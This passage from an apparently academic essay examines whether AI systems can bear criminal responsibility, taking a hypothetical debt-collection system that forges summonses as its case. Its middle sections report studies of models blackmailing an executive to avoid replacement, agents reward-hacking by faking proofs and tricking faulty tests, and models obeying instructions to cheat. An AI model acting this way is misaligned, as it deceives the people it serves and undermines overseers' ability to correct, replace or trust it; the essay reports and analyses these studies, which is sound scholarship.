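A second study of 334 people kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. The workers received slightly less blame when they raided the village the government had in mind (3.89) than when they raided a different one (4.27). Participants blamed the government about equally in both cases, so they probably didn't rate the workers lower just because they shifted blame to the government.

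Phillips and Shaw then found that when the government had planned the attack, participants were more likely to say that it had *made* the workers attack. This judgement statistically accounted for part of the reduction in blame, but participants' views of how badly the planner had behaved did not. The same pattern appeared across four stories in samples of 189 and 405 people. In a final study of 300 people, participants didn't think that deliberately creating a situation made the situation itself put more pressure on the person who acted.

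These results fit the idea that people look for a causal source, but they don't prove it. The researchers randomly varied the planner's intentions, but they measured the causal judgements without varying them. Participants might have decided for some other reason that the workers were less to blame, and then described the government as having made them attack.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, replicated the basic effect with new stories and tried to find out which part of manipulation produces it. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each. In one story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he knocks over a table to kill a man, as the tourist planned. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into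 the coffee, and the businessman kills the man to avoid being scalded. Participants rated each character's responsibility from 1 to 7 on a combined measure of causation, free will, moral responsibility and blame. Across all the stories, characters in the businessman's position scored 3.5 when another person had manipulated them and 5.7 when they hadn't been manipulated.

The later experiments added the features of manipulation gradually. It made no clear difference whether the first cause was human, acted intentionally, or foresaw what the second person would do. When the second person meant to kill, his rating fell by about 0.4 points if the first person intended the second person's action, and by about 0.6 if the first person intended the death and caused it by changing the second person's surroundings. It fell by 1.8 points if the first person bypassed the second person's normal reasoning,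 for example with a drug, instead of changing his surroundings.

As a description of what people think, this supports Waller's emphasis on intention rather than Gudmunsen's rule. It also suggests that the *kind* of influence matters more than either of them allows. An instruction to an AI system is a bit like a change in its surroundings, because the system can consider it and sometimes refuse. Training is more like the drug, because it changes how the system decides. People might therefore be more willing to excuse a system for what a developer deliberately trained it to do than for what a manager told it to do.

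However, that is a guess. Unlike a new AI system, the drugged businessman had a character of his own before he drank the coffee, and these experiments didn't cover AI systems that could deserve blame.

### Comparison with the legal test

English courts generally treat a free and informed choice as the chooser's own, however predictable it was. A clerk who knowingly forges a summons for his manager is guilty, and it doesn't matter that the manager would have found another clerk if this one had refused. Deery and Nahmias's test gives that fact much more weight, because the manager's decision is then a more stable cause of the forgery. The two approaches are easier to reconcile when the clerk believes the manager's lie that the summons is genuine. His choice isn't informed, and the manager is using his ignorance to control what he does.

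They also differ over hidden purposes. The workers in Phillips and Shaw's story didn't know about the government's plan, yet participants blamed them less because of it. In the *Field* case, the courts held that a secret wish to kill doesn't by itself make another person's decision uninformed. The legal rule seems fairer here, because a defendant's guilt shouldn't depend on a stranger's plans if those plans didn't change what he knew or could choose.

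The American defence of entrapment protects people whom government agents have induced to commit crimes. Phillips and Shaw point out that courts applying it have focused on whether the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime and how strong the inducement was, so it may be less of an exception than it looks. Their results suggest that jurors may also care whether the agents meant the crime to happen.

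To apply the legal rule to an AI system, a court would have to decide whether the system can make a free and informed choice. The causal test avoids this question because investigators can compare the effects of an instruction and a reward instead. But the comparison wouldn't show what anyone at either company knew.

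## Which kinds of autonomy and goal-directedness matter

To decide whether an AI system had made a free and informed choice, a court would need to know which of the system's abilities to consider. People call a system autonomous if it can work for hours without supervision, surprise its developers or find its own way to a target. Many innocent human agents can do these things too.

### Five properties that innocent people can have

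"Autonomy" can mean acting unsupervised, being unpredictable, pursuing goals, revising one's own goals, or responding to moral and legal reasons. Only the last explains much about why criminal law treats some human agents as guilty and others as innocent.

In *White v Ridley*, an airline flew cannabis to Australia without any help from the man who had sent it. The airline was innocent because it didn't know what it was carrying. Lack of supervision makes it harder for the principal to stop the agent, but it doesn't change what the agent knows. Likewise, a clerk who knowingly forges a summons is guilty even if his manager supervises him the whole time.

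Predictability depends on what observers know, so it mainly affects their fault. The less the manager could have foreseen, the better his excuse, but excusing him doesn't make the system guilty. A toddler with a box of matches is unpredictable but isn't guilty of arson, while a professional assassin is guilty of murder even though she may be very predictable once somebody has paid her.

Pursuing goals is more relevant, because many crimes require intention and a thing with no goals can't intend anything. But having goals isn't enough for criminal responsibility. A guided missile follows its target, but nobody would prosecute it. A nine-year-old who empties his father's till to buy sweets has a goal and a plan, but may be too young to be held responsible. A clerk may work hard to serve summonses he wrongly believes are genuine, but his mistake can make him innocent.

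Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that criminologists should stop treating AI agents only as tools, because crimes may increasingly emerge from interactions between machines that no human directs. This is a reasonable case for studying AI agents as participants in crime. But the argument draws on actor-network theory, which gives humans and non-humans equal importance in explaining society and so provides no basis for deciding which of them to blame for a crime.

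The ability to revise one's goals is neither sufficient nor necessary for guilt. Children change their goals all the time, and that doesn't make them guilty. A man who has loved money all his life and has never thought of changing is still guilty when he steals. The ability to revise one's goals matters more in moral philosophy, where Hakli and Mäkelä hold that motives an agent can't shed aren't authentically its own.

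Someone who responds to moral and legal reasons can see that a fact counts against an act and hold back because of it. In England a child under ten is innocent whatever he understands, but the age limit makes most sense as a rough proxy for this ability. The older rule in *Manley* depended on whether the boy knew he was doing wrong. Under the *M'Naghten* rules of 1843, an adult with a disease of the mind has a defence if the disease left him not knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong.

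The other grounds of innocence fit too. The bookkeeper in *R v Butt* could respond to reasons, but a colleague had hidden the one fact that would have made him refuse. A woman acting under duress can respond to reasons and knows the facts, but someone has given her an overwhelming reason to commit the crime. So an agent generally stops being innocent when she can respond to the reasons against a crime, knows the facts behind them and has a fair chance to act on them. An AI system could have the other four properties to a very high degree and still be an innocent instrument, like the missile or the child.

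### A mouse, a garage fire and a forged summons

Computer scientists have formally defined agency, intention and goal-directedness, which makes it easier to see what a test of an AI system could show.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left.

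Now suppose someone puts the cheese in the left square nine times out of ten and gives the mouse time to learn this. Going right then succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. A mouse that went right out of habit would have done just as well before the change, but it wouldn't switch, so only the first mouse is an agent on this definition.

A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat wouldn't adapt either if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. It would still turn the heater on in cold weather. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. The same seems true of an ordinary guided missile. It would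 steer away from its target if its fins were wired backwards, so much of its apparent purpose comes from its engineers.

A language model is somewhere in between, because its training is over but it can still adapt to what it reads. The debt-collection system would pass the test if it went back to sending reminders after investigators told it that debtors now throw away anything resembling a court paper. A fox would pass too, so being an agent in this sense is far from sufficient for guilt.

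Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. The definition also covers the steps in a plan, so a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee intends to stay on.

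Forgery requires an intention that somebody will accept the false document as genuine and act on it. If the debtors were going to believe that a court had summoned them whatever letter the system sent, an ordinary reminder would bring in just as much money, and the system would have no reason to forge a summons. So it intended the false belief, as a means to the money. If the debtors were instead going to lose sleep whatever it sent, the system would still forge the summons, because their lost sleep wouldn't bring in any money. Their distress was therefore only a side effect.

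Ward and colleagues capture only direct intention, where the agent wants the outcome as an end or as a means. English law sometimes goes further. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find that a defendant intended a result that he knew was virtually certain, even if he didn't want it. Bob knew what would happen to Alice's car, so an English jury could find that he intended to destroy it.

Nobody can read an AI system's wishes directly, so the definition of intention also has a behavioural version, in which observers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. One example is a system that had learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been intending to get the coin. A system trained with coins in many different places did change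 course. The first system had picked up a goal its designers never meant to give it, which may also have happened in version D, where the system forges against its training.

Simpler systems may lack the link between wanting and acting. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, on which someone acts with an intention if she wants a result, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This account doesn't require planning, but a system that repeats whatever earned rewards in training, with no model of what its actions do, may not believe anything about their results. If the collection system forged summonses only because similar letters had earned rewards, it would be hard to say that it intended to deceive the debtors.

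Goal-directedness comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure it by how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume it is pursuing a certain goal than if we assume it acts at random. Take a mouse on a dry floor that can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right. If it heads for the cheese with probability p, its score is

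ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. One that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese explains its behaviour just as well.

The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, because each decision can add evidence that the behaviour isn't random. A missile that makes hundreds of perfect corrections could therefore score far higher than a clerk who makes a single wicked decision, so the score doesn't measure guilt.

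### Whether anyone can measure a goal

MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score depends heavily on which outcomes the investigators examine. If they recorded only whether letters went out on time, they could miss that a system was trying to frighten debtors. The score can also change with circumstances.

Later work has tried to separate a system's goals from its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities. In one task, a model measures some blocks and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. If two random blocks would make a 15 cm tower on average, a model making full use of its measuring skill would reach 18 cm, and the model actually reaches 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of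 full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Those models are now old, so the paper's definition is more useful than its scores.

Everitt and colleagues also observe that ethics often requires an agent to be only *partly* goal-directed, since it is good to make money but not by fraud. A collection system that could forge summonses but did not would score lower on a test of how much money it collected. High goal-directedness can therefore indicate that a system is ignoring the reasons that matter most to responsibility.

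Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, as it tried to find its way through mazes. When they put a key in a maze with no door to unlock, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze that broadly fitted the model's moves. They conclude that behaviour alone isn't enough to establish how an agent represents and pursues its goals. A court would have similar trouble with a false summons, because a system that had misread the debtor's file and a system that had registered that the summons was false might send the same letter.

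Some researchers are more pessimistic. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can objectively measure goal-directedness from either a model's behaviour or its internal states. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the related argument that whether a system meaningfully has a goal nearly always depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

This is less of a problem in court than in science, because the definition of the offence fixes much of the reference point. To decide whether a system had the intent that forgery requires, investigators need to know whether it sent the letters because debtors would take them as genuine, not have a complete theory of its goals. They would still have to choose which alternatives to test, and competing experts could choose differently, as they could when looking for a causal source.

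Measurements like these can be useful even if the system is innocent. *Operational Agency* treats a system's goal-directedness as evidence about the people behind it, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) suggests holding manufacturers to a higher standard for harm their systems cause intentionally than for accidental harm.

### What AI agents do with dishonest instructions

The ability to act unsupervised has grown very quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures it by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of around 50 minutes on METR's test tasks, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The title of a more recent METR report summarises developments since then: *AI R&D-relevant model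 capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and that agents do worse on messier ones. Even a perfect measure of time horizons would be little help in judging whether a system is innocent. Being able to complete a longer task doesn't make an agent guiltier, just as a courier is no guiltier for driving a parcel across Europe than for taking it to the next street.

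The evidence is better on how AI agents respond to a request to do wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 390 people to write instructions for a person or an AI that would report die rolls for them. Higher reports earned more money, so telling the agent to report a six every time meant telling it to cheat as much as possible. The researchers gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people they paid to comply. They then ran a similar experiment in which the agent reported taxable income and the tax went to the Red Cross.

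Across the two experiments, people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much less advanced than today's, so current rates may be very different. Still, in version A, where the manager orders the forgery, a human clerk would have given the debtors some protection that these models mostly wouldn't have given.

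The same researchers also studied the people giving the orders. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give a machine explicit rules, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A vague goal seems to let people ask a machine to cheat without saying so explicitly.

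The manager in version C also sets a goal and says nothing about method. These results don't show what he knew, and setting a lawful collection target is more innocent than setting a dial that explicitly trades accuracy for profit. But the results are a good reason not to assume that someone who leaves the method to a machine has no idea what it might do.

### Cheating that nobody asked for

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) details the blackmail test that the Law Commission described. Anthropic gave each of 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In the main experiment, it also told the model to promote American interests. The model then learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day with a system that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1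 in 80 per cent, GPT-4o in 15 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

Models often did such things even when Anthropic had directly told them not to. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged the ethical problem and then recommended blackmail. The blackmail stopped when the model had no conflict with the company's goals and the emails made clear that nobody would replace it. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would look for roughly this result as a sign that the model had intended to protect itself or its goal.

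The test was artificial because Anthropic deliberately closed off the model's other options. Anthropic found that models preferred ethical methods when those were available, and at the time it knew of no case in real use like the one in the test.

More recent cases involve groups of agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the fakes. The technology site tbreak reports that the group "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, for instance by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints.

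The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The Foundation had no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it. This may be because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how cheating spreads. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that tricked the test. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's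 cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest.

Rejecting the cheats was of limited help. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one. When an honest agent gave a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent cheated if the record showed that the system had accepted it.

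These results suggest that many of the agents responded more strongly to signs of approval than to the rule or the reason behind it. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. The results don't show that the agents would be innocent, since a clerk who forges because everyone else in the office does it is still guilty.

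### What a refusal shows

An AI system that refuses to forge a summons might understand why forgery is wrong, or its training might simply have made refusals likely after such requests, or both. Parents train children to say that stealing is wrong long before the children understand why, and we don't hold this against the adults they become. A better test is whether the system still refuses in the right cases when the wording of a request suggests one response and the reason against it supports another.

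Ward and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused, although his knowing already made the translation, if anything, less dangerous. Perhaps GPT-4 hadn't recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembled a courier deceived about what he was carrying. Or perhaps the name itself set off the refusal.

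GPT-4 did better in another example. It wouldn't recommend aspirin to a user who thought he was having a heart attack, and told him to call for help. When he said an ambulance was already coming, it advised him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic. GPT-4 changed its answer when the new fact removed the main reason for the first one.

Köbis and colleagues added messages to discourage cheating. Some reminded the models that dishonesty is wrong or that a false report is dishonest, and another flatly prohibited false reports. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still cheated in most runs unless the flat prohibition came at the very end of the user's request. Someone who cared about honesty wouldn't need the rule to appear in a particular place. However, the models cheated less in the tax task, and most responded better there to the milder messages. They may have been responding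 to the stronger reasons against cheating a charity, or may just have seen more warnings about tax fraud in training.

A human refusal is also easier to interpret because the person may have to give something up. The people who refused to cheat gave up money, whereas a model that refuses gives up nothing that we know of.

Reporting a fault, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, is stronger evidence than a bare refusal. The model had to identify what was wrong, and it told someone even when the record suggested that cheating was acceptable. But all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain the result. Reporting a kind of wrongdoing that the model's developer had never thought about would be more impressive.

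Failing to refuse doesn't show that a system can't respond to reasons either. Weak-willed people often know that they are doing wrong. Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible person to recognise reasons, including moral ones, fairly regularly, but not always to act on them. It is enough that there is some good reason she would act on. The blackmailing models wrote that blackmail was wrong and did it anyway, but this doesn't establish that they fit this description, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour. Anthropic also found that Claude misbehaved more when it had stated that the situation was real, which is the opposite of what we would expect from an agent worried about harming someone.

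Investigators could test the debt-collection system with pairs of requests. One could ask for a specimen summons to train court staff, which is harmless but contains all the alarming words. The other could ask for a "final notice" that never mentions a summons but carries the court's crest and an invented case number. A system that refuses the first and writes the second is reacting to words. If it reliably wrote the harmless document and refused the deceptive one, across many kinds of wrongdoing and with no sign that anyone was checking, that would be good evidence of the kind of reasons-responsiveness that many compatibilists require. No test of behaviour is likely to convince people who think that understanding requires consciousness.

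### Thresholds for sharing the blame

The thresholds below run roughly from easiest to hardest to meet. A system could meet a later one without meeting every earlier one, and meeting them would not make it legally guilty while the law doesn't treat it as a person.

1. The system acts unsupervised or unpredictably. None of the theories of blame discussed here treats this as enough. It matters because it affects what the people around the system can foresee and prevent.
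2. The system adapts to the effects of its actions. It is then an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition, and Campedelli would want criminologists to study it as one. Many current AI agents meet this threshold when someone tells them what has changed, but so do foxes.
3. The system intends the forbidden result and has registered the facts that make it forbidden. On a functional view of the mind, it then has the mens rea for forgery, and Hallevy's direct liability model would allow a court to convict it. The blackmail tests are fairly good evidence that some systems can form such intentions.
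4. A lasting bad trait explains what the system did. Altehenger and colleagues would then call it blameworthy, in a sense that justifies disapproval but not punishment. Such traits are hard to establish. Vaid found that agents who had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.
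5. The system acts on desires that it wants to act on. This is Frankfurt's condition, and he would ignore where the desires came from. A language model can easily *say* that it approves of its own desires, which makes this very hard to test.
6. The system can recognise moral and legal reasons and act on them. Compatibilists who ignore history would hold it responsible if it also knew the relevant facts and had a fair chance to refuse. This is the most defensible threshold for criminal guilt, because it best matches the way the law separates a deceived courier from a willing accomplice. The evidence on current systems is mixed.
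7. The system has made its way of deciding its own by learning how its choices affect others and why they might fairly blame it. Fischer's theory requires this history.
8. The system can revise its basic motives, and no other agent is the causal source of what it does. The first condition would answer Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about motives that a robot can't shed, although they doubt that any robot could meet it. The second is Gudmunsen's. Current systems generally fail the first condition.
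9. No threshold is high enough. This is Pereboom's view of the blame that people deserve simply for knowingly doing wrong, and he would say the same about the manager.

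## Whether responsibility moves to the AI system or is only added

Suppose a later version of the debt-collection system can recognise the reasons against forgery and act on them, but forges a summons anyway. The system then deserves some blame. That does not by itself reduce the manager's blame, because there is no fixed amount of blame for the two to share.

### Two people, one crime

One person's guilt doesn't normally reduce another's. If two men who have never met shoot a third man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, both are murderers, and neither can ask for half the punishment because the other also fired. Likewise, a manager and the willing clerk who forges a summons for him can both be fully guilty, and in German law both may even be perpetrators.

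The philosopher Michael Zimmerman criticised the idea of a fixed sum of responsibility in 1985. How responsible someone is for a harm depends on what he did, what he knew and how freely he chose. Another person's guilt doesn't itself change how responsible he is, although that person's involvement can change any of these three things. If a clerk hides a forgery from his manager, the manager may be excused because he didn't know about it, but not because the clerk is guilty.

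In version A, the manager is just as much to blame whether the system has a conscience or is mindless, because his order, knowledge and intention are the same. In version C, he is less to blame than in version A because he set a lawful target and didn't know what would follow. He would have the same excuse if the system were not a moral agent.

Compensation, by contrast, is usually a fixed sum. If the debtors lost £100,000, anything they recover from the developer is deducted from what they can recover from the collection firm. Courts often divide damages by percentages of fault, which probably makes it easier to imagine that blame divides the same way.

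### Transfer, sharing and gaps

If an AI system could be responsible, it might share responsibility with the manager, who would remain fully responsible. Alternatively, responsibility might transfer to the system, and the manager's would end as a result. If neither the system nor any person is responsible, there is a responsibility gap.

In version A, the natural result is that the firm and the system share responsibility. Moving responsibility from the firm to the system is harder to justify morally, but the law could do it through the rule that a free and informed choice belongs to the person who makes it. Suppose the firm carelessly gives its system a copy of the court's crest and never checks the letters. If the system is an instrument, the forged summonses result from the firm's carelessness. But if the system can choose freely, the firm's lawyer can use the argument that succeeded in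 *Kennedy*, that the system's choice to forge was its own and the firm didn't cause what followed.

The firm behaved identically in both cases, so it is hard to see why it should be less to blame in the second. The argument wouldn't always succeed, because courts sometimes hold people liable for failing to guard against someone else's wrongdoing. But it suggests that treating machines as responsible would help careless people more than deliberate criminals, since a manager who wanted the forgery would still be liable as an accessory to the system's crime.

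### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004, in a paper about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, sets out the reasoning behind such gaps, which is roughly this:

1. Only a moral agent can be morally responsible, and current AI systems aren't moral agents.
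2. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
3. When an AI system acts on its own, people may lose that control or foresight.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that AI systems do.
5. But somebody ought to be.

Sparrow considers each candidate for responsibility in turn, as Nyholm (2017) recounts in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. The programmers can't fully predict or control what the weapon will do, and the commanding officer's orders don't fully determine it. Sparrow accepts that the weapon acts for reasons of its own, but thinks it makes no sense to hold it responsible because it can't suffer from punishment. In version C, the developer, the manager and the debt-collection system seem to escape responsibility for much the same reasons.

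One reply is that somebody chose to use the system. Nyholm imagines a dangerous machine that runs on a randomising algorithm. A user who knows he can't predict or control it but switches it on anyway is responsible for the harm it does, so unpredictability alone doesn't create a responsibility gap. Nyholm thinks a gap would require a machine that acts independently in some stronger sense, whereas people start, supervise and manage most current automated cars and weapons. He would judge responsibility as we do for teams whose members work under someone's authority.

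Köhler agrees that people supervise these systems but denies that the two work together. He thinks the systems are more like animals that people use as instruments. If a man sets his dog on a neighbour, he is responsible for the bite, even though the dog decides where to bite.

These replies only partly close the gap. They are convincing when people know about the danger, but even then they justify blaming the manager for taking a risk, not for forgery. A dog owner with no reason to expect a bite may not be to blame at all, and the manager in version C could be in the same position before the first complaint.

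Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there are too many responsible people, not too few. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to call it bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and assure them he took care. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable in this way if she caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did everything the obligation required. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, the people who may be answerable include its engineers, testers, interface designers and users.

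In the case of the summonses, the developer and the firm would therefore both owe the debtors an explanation. That is worth having, but Matthias and Sparrow were also asking who is to blame. The lorry driver is answerable for the child's death but deserves no blame for it, so many people can be answerable for a harm even when no one is to blame.

Perhaps some gaps in blame are tolerable. If a healthy driver has her first seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist, nobody is to blame, and we don't usually see that as a failure of morality. The claim that somebody *ought* to be responsible may be appealing partly because of the fixed-sum picture, on which the blame for every harm has to go somewhere. John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people badly want to punish someone for what a robot did but nobody is a suitable target. But a strong desire to punish someone doesn't show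 that anyone is to blame, and acting on it could mean punishing whoever was closest to the harm.

This seems right for rare accidents whose victims receive compensation. It is less convincing when a company creates the gap. A company that gives its system a million tasks may be able to predict that some will end in fraud, though not which ones. If it also prefers the system to a clerk because nobody will go to prison, tolerating the gap rewards the company for that choice.

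### What a machine would need before anyone could punish it

Holding the system itself responsible might not fill the gap, because even a blameworthy system would be difficult to punish. As Sparrow argues, it may have nothing to lose. A fine would have little effect on a system that owns nothing, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that AI persons without assets couldn't pay damages either. A court could order the system's deletion, and the threat of that might deter some systems, since models in Anthropic's tests blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. But if the purpose of punishment is to make the offender suffer what it deserves, we would also need to know that deletion is bad *for the system*, and the blackmail doesn't establish that.

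It is also unclear which system to punish. Suppose the firm runs forty copies of the same model, one of them forges a summons in March, and the developer replaces the model in April. Punishing the other thirty-nine copies seems wrong because they didn't forge the summons, even though they are identical to the copy that did. Punishing the April model seems wrong because it is only a replacement. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that both blame and promises depend on an identity that lasts over time, and that a consistent personality isn't enough to give a model one. A robot whose memory exists only in its body and can't be backed up would be an easier case.

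*How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human principal, so that debtors can find out whose system wrote to them. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units with stable goals. The article proposes a legal entity with a human owner, called an "A-corp", to do both, and expects the resulting units to respond rationally to incentives such as liability.

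The law can decide whether something remains the same entity even when there is no natural answer. A company can replace all its staff and still owe last year's debts, because the law treats it as the same company. Lawmakers could create a register for AI systems like the one for companies. This would settle who has to pay, but it wouldn't show that a new version of a model deserves blame for what the old version did.

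Finally, a defendant needs standing in court. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that scholars and law reform bodies have proposed legal personality for AI systems as a way to deal with liability. The Law Commission also raises the question in its discussion paper, although Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personality for AI. Legal personality wouldn't be quite enough, because someone also has to instruct the system's lawyers, as directors do for a company. If the developer did this, it might want the system to be convicted.

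### The comparison with companies

Abbott and Sarch use the law on companies to argue that punishing AI is at least coherent. They offer three answers to the usual objection that a machine can't have a guilty mind. The law could attribute a person's mental state to the machine, as it already does with companies. It could use strict liability, which requires no guilty mind. Or it could work out what would count as intention or knowledge in the machine itself. They think punishment might deter people and express condemnation of the harm.

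They still conclude that punishing AI systems isn't justified. It would require radical legal changes, and it could confuse what punishment is, indirectly harm other people, and create pressure to give AI systems rights. Modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring most of the same benefits.

The philosopher Christian List goes further in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the world, and List tentatively argues that under certain conditions AI systems, like companies, might be responsible moral agents with limited rights. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Abbott and Sarch discuss legal culpability and explicitly don't claim that AI has genuine moral responsibility, while List considers what some AI system might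 one day be. A system could meet List's conditions for moral agency and still be a poor candidate for punishment.

The comparison with a company is weakest on deterrence. A fine deters a company because its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs, and those people can change what the company does. A fine on the debt-collection system would deter in the same way only if the firm or the developer had to pay it, and then it would be simpler to fine them directly.

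### Whether people who blame the machine blame its makers less

Even if responsibility isn't a fixed sum, jurors and the public may treat it as one. A company could then benefit from describing its product as an independent agent. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and the results depend heavily on how participants could answer.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. Each participant judged two cases, dividing 100 per cent of the fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the AI wasn't a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. Three participants who had given identical first answers about a leaked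 manuscript reacted quite differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, first participant | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second answer, second participant | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, third participant | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third blamed the deployer less than before and more than doubled the victim's share, which in a real case could reduce the victim's compensation.

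Participants had blamed the AI in 97 answers, and in 73 per cent of these they moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. If proportional scaling is the benchmark, the figure falls to 27 per cent. So blame for an AI system isn't always indirect blame for its deployer. But the shares had to total 100, so participants had to put the AI's share somewhere. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still included, so some of the movement may just be people changing their minds.

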